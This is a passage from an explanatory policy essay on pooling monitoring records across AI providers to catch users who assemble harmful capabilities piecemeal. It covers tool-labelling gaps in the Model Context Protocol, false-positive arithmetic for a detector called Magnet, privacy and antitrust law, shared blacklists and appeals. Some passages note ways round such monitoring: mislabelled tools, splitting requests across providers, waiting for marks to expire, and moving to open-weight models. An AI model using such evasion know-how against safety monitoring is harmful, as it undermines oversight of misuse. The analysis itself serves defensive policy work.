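According to a March post from Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers have no labels, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. A dishonest supplier can also label a tool read-only when it deletes files, so hosts must not trust labels from suppliers they don't know. About 17% of users had turned on GitHub's read-only mode, the closest thing in use to filtering tools by label. GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed labels for trust and sensitivity, which would help a host detect when all three parts of Willison's combination are present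 in one session. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, according to a Model Context Protocol working group page.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, tested a more detailed inventory, modelled on the component lists that software companies give their customers. For each tool, it records the description, the permitted inputs, whether the tool supplies or sends out sensitive data, and the server's checks and logs. The inventory was moderately good (F1 score of 0.727) at finding four kinds of design mistake, such as a missing log or a recipient field that accepts any address. After the researchers improved the servers, it found 16 problems, down from 27.

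The inventory couldn't show whether data had actually passed from one tool to another, so Hao and Tan needed a record of the calls. Directories such as Anthropic's could require an inventory from every supplier they list, but the record of calls would have to come from the host or a gateway that handles every call.

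## What monitoring across providers would cost

A host's record covers the work of one person or firm, and the user or employer often wants that work checked. A pool of AI providers would hold records on most people who use AI. Nearly all of them have done nothing wrong, so even a small error rate would affect many innocent people.

### How many innocent people Magnet would flag

Magnet, the detector that counts the components a user has obtained, had 75.0% recall and about 95.5% precision in testing. Isak and Dressman call their 336 test scenarios balanced but don't give the exact split. If half were attacks, Magnet caught 126 of 168 attacks and wrongly flagged 6 of 168 innocent records, a false-positive rate of about 3.6%.

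Now suppose a billion people use AI and one in a million of them is assembling a harm:

| | Harmful users | Innocent users |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | almost 1 billion |
| Flagged by Magnet | 750 | about 36 million |

Magnet would flag about 48,000 innocent people for each harmful one. Its precision was high in the test only because so many of the test cases were attacks.

The 3.6% is uncertain because it is based on only six mistakes, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. It may be too high for ordinary use, since the failed attack attempts among the innocent records probably looked more suspicious. But a provider that watched for fifty harms instead of two would have many more ways to flag somebody, which could raise the rate. The number of harmful users is invented, but even if it were a hundred times higher, there would still be almost 500 false flags for each true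 one.

If investigators could handle ten false flags for each true one, the detector could wrongly flag only 7,500 of the billion people, a rate of 0.00075%. That is nearly 5,000 times lower than Magnet's rate. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector was this good would require a much larger test, in which it cleared about 400,000 innocent records without a mistake.

A second check could remove most of the false flags. Suppose it cleared 99.9% of the innocent people Magnet had flagged and kept 90% of the harmful ones. That would leave about 36,000 innocent people and 675 harmful ones, or about 53 innocent people for each harmful one. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and someone who teaches computer security might well look like an attacker to both.

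Human reviewers could manage 36,000 cases, but reviewing all 36 million at five minutes each would take 3 million hours and mean reading the private conversations of 36 million innocent people.

### Why pooling harmless components adds false alarms

Magnet sometimes misreads a record. Pooling would cause false alarms even if every mark were correct, because honest people also obtain web pages and translations.

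In the earlier example, an alarm needed four of five components, and pooling three providers' records set it off for about 2.1% of honest customers. If p is the chance that a customer has any one component, independently of the others, the chance of having at least four is:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At any one provider, a customer had a 10% chance of having a given component, so the chance of finding four together is only about 0.05%. In the pool, the chance of having a given component was 27.1%, less than three times as high, but finding four together is about 46 times as likely. Better classifiers wouldn't change this, since the customers really do have the components.

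This table shows how much rarer components would help. It gives the number of honest customers who would set off an alarm, out of a billion who use all three providers:

| Honest customers with each component, per provider | Alarms at one provider | Alarms in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 460,000 | 21 million |
| 5% | 30,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1% | 50 | 3,800 |

Only the pool in the last row stays below 7,500 false flags, and that is for a single harm whose components occur independently.

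Requiring one rare component would reduce false alarms when the others are common. Suppose one of the five appears in only 0.1% of records at each provider, and the alarm requires it plus three of the other four. The pool would then flag about 0.02% of honest customers instead of 2.1%. But the alarm would miss anyone who got the rare component from an open-weight model.

Providers could also delete old marks. Suppose the 10% covers the marks that honest customers collect at a steady rate over a year. If providers deleted each mark after three months, the share of honest customers over the threshold at any one time would fall from 2.1% to about 0.016%. Deletion would also protect privacy, but a patient person could wait for the early marks to disappear.

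### What privacy law allows

Isak and Dressman suggest investigating payment cards, device fingerprints and IP addresses as ways to link several accounts to one person. They also want monitoring that works whichever company's model someone uses. A more reliable way to link accounts would catch more offenders, but it would also add more information about everyone else to the pool.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. A pool would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which can include preventing fraud. Each provider would have to show that the sharing was necessary and that customers' interests didn't outweigh it. This is much easier to show for a customer caught building a phishing kit than for millions of people who ordered web pages. A similar distinction between suspects and everyone else led to the closure of TMNL.

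Conversations also reveal people's health, religion, politics and sex lives, and legitimate interests aren't enough to justify processing that information. Further limits can apply to records of suspected crimes. In the Netherlands, companies that want to share a blacklist of suspected offenders generally need a licence from the data protection authority.

The GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it. A court might treat a pool's component count the same way, even if an employee at each provider formally closed the account.

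American law depends more on what is shared. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing the contents, with exceptions that include the user's consent. Companies may generally give other private firms customer records that don't reveal contents. If the Act covers AI conversations, a provider could probably tell a rival a customer's email address, but not what the customer had obtained. A mark for "payment page" seems to count as contents, which the Act defines as anything about the substance or meaning of a message.

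Providers could ask for consent in their terms of service. It is also unsettled how far a law written for email and rented computers applies to a conversation with an AI model. The more a provider uses conversations for its own purposes, such as training, the weaker the argument that it only stores or processes them for the customer.

The exception for cybersecurity is clearer. The 2015 information-sharing law lets companies send threat intelligence to government agencies despite laws against disclosing personal information, as the trade publication PYMNTS explains. But it lapsed during the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, and Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that Congress moved its next expiry from 30 September to 11 December. Such short extensions make it hard for companies to build a permanent system that relies on the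 law.

### When rivals refuse the same customer

Competition law is mainly a problem when providers act together on the information they share. If several AI providers agree to refuse a customer, an American court might treat the agreement as a group boycott. They run less risk if each receives a warning, investigates it and decides for itself how to respond.

Sharing information about customers who split their orders has a precedent from the 1920s, when American builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price. Some reserved the full amount from several manufacturers and took all of it if the price rose. The manufacturers exchanged contract details to find the duplicates, and in 1925 the Supreme Court held that sharing information to prevent this fraud was lawful.

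In 2006, the European Court of Justice accepted a shared register of borrowers, with conditions. The market couldn't be highly concentrated, the register couldn't reveal which lender had supplied an entry, and lenders had to be able to join on equal terms. A pool limited to the six largest AI companies would have trouble meeting at least the first and last of these conditions.

Safety isn't a reliable defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the case may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Most of the experts think existing law can deal with genuine safety cooperation, though many want the agencies to issue guidance.

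Companies may avoid sharing information even when it would be legal. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes in-house lawyers who won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and getting an official opinion on a specific plan can take months. The Frontier Model Forum's director testified that members had talked cautiously about how to identify model copying, but had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. The article's two writers have a stake in this issue, since their institute advised on a bill to change the law.

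Evan Miller, a lawyer, is less worried. He argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have several legal ways to do safety work together. But lawsuits are still a risk. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports a September case alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at paying subscribers' expense. The case isn't about sharing customer records, but a cautious legal department will notice that private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the government's enforcement policy.

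### The proposed safe harbour

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, would protect some of this cooperation from antitrust claims. It covers AI risks such as weapons development, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of control over an AI system, and model copying by China and three other countries. Companies could exchange information about these risks in good faith. They could also agree to delay or limit the use of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

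A company that relied on the bill in court would have to prove that it acted only for security. It would also need internal controls to stop staff from using the information for anything else. Even then, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the cooperation if it was likely to increase the risks overall.

The bill would do little about the fake shop. Ordinary fraud isn't a covered risk, and the protection for sharing information excludes boycotts. Providers that wanted a common ban list might argue that it is an agreed limit on the use of AI, but they would need to tie it to a covered risk and give notice. The bill also changes only antitrust law, so it wouldn't protect a company that violated the Stored Communications Act by sharing conversations.

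*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) lists Google and several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Neither attempt had put a safe harbour into law by early December 2026, and the July bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless it passes first.

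Cooperation between providers became politically harder in September, when Anthropic's chief executive asked for permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

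Much of this criticism is about coordinated slowdowns, which could directly reduce competition. Warning another company about a dangerous customer is easier to defend, but the July bill covers both in the same section. Guidance from the antitrust agencies could separate them, and in May the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity in their new guidelines. Guidance alone wouldn't stop private lawsuits, though.

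### What the EU AI Act requires providers to assess

The EU AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to consider some combinations. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect public health, safety or society across the EU. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it must consider a model's access to tools, including other AI models, and its interactions with other AI systems as possible sources of risk.

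In Spera's example, the developer of a model that supplies capability u1 would have to consider whether people could easily get u2 from another tool. Under the code, tests should also reflect how a capable offender would use the model, so they should include the tools such a person would have.

But these duties are about what a model could do, and don't require providers to compare what their customers have obtained. The code focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a fake shop is far too small to count.

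Providers must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, which might hear about the same attack from several companies. As with the proposed SAFE exchange, a provider can report an attack only if it knows that its model was involved. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

### Shared blacklists and the right to appeal

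A ban normally cuts someone off from one service. If providers shared a blacklist, one company's mistake could shut a person out of every leading model at once, possibly without explanation. People who need AI for their work or studies could lose a job or fail to finish a degree as a result. People with unusual but lawful interests would be especially at risk, because their records look least like everyone else's.

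Payment companies already run a list with some of these problems. When a bank stops processing a shop's card payments because of suspected fraud, it may have to add the shop to a Mastercard database called MATCH, which other banks consult before accepting a new customer. Entries stay for five years, and usually only the bank that added the shop can ask for its removal.

A better design could borrow safeguards from credit reporting and fraud prevention. Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied it. The person can see and dispute the report, and the agency must usually investigate within 30 days. Cifas, a British fraud database, expects its members to have enough evidence to report a case to the police before they add anyone to it.

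An AI pool could copy these rules and let entries expire after a year unless a provider found new evidence. An outside auditor could recheck a random sample and publish the share that were wrong, an important figure missing from Lantern's data. Providers might need to delay notifying a suspect during a police investigation, but the delay should have a limit.

Appeals work only if there are few mistakes to correct. If 1% of Magnet's 36 million innocent users appealed, there would be 360,000 cases, most of them from people who should never have been flagged. A pool would therefore need high standards for adding people, and component counts alone wouldn't meet them.

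### Research, small companies and users who leave

Monitoring can change what people do even if no provider bans them. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell sharply after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. A virologist, a security researcher or a journalist investigating extremists might similarly avoid useful questions if several companies were tracking the answers they received, and some of the lost work would be research that makes people safer.

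Providers could register researchers in advance, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity, and treat an alarm about a registered researcher as a reason to ask questions. Registration wouldn't help students and amateurs with no institution to vouch for them. Limiting the pool to a few severe harms would protect many more people, because ordinary reading about terrorism or disease would not be added to it.

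Small AI companies have a different complaint, which is that the members of a pool could set expensive standards and then describe any competitor that couldn't meet them as unsafe. Members might also learn which customers a smaller company was attracting. They could flag a start-up that tested their models extensively as a suspected copier, and cut it off from the tools it needed to compete. One expert quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". No start-ups belong to the Frontier Model Forum, according to Just Security.

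An independent body could run the pool instead, admitting any provider on equal terms and charging each according to its size. Private matching would keep members from seeing each other's customer lists. The body could also offer small companies free screening software, as SecureDNA does for gene suppliers. These measures would address most of the complaint, but the largest members would supply most of the data and probably have the most influence.

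Finally, monitoring may push people towards models that nobody monitors. The most careful offenders would probably leave first, along with honest customers who value their privacy. If half of the 1,000 harmful users in the first calculation moved to open-weight models, Magnet would detect 375 instead of 750, but it would still flag about as many innocent people.

People who leave monitored providers for open models still get weaker versions of the most dangerous capabilities, but the gap is shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025, as Just Security reports. People lose nothing by switching for a web page or a translation, so a pool that tracked those tasks would mostly hold records of people who had nothing to hide.
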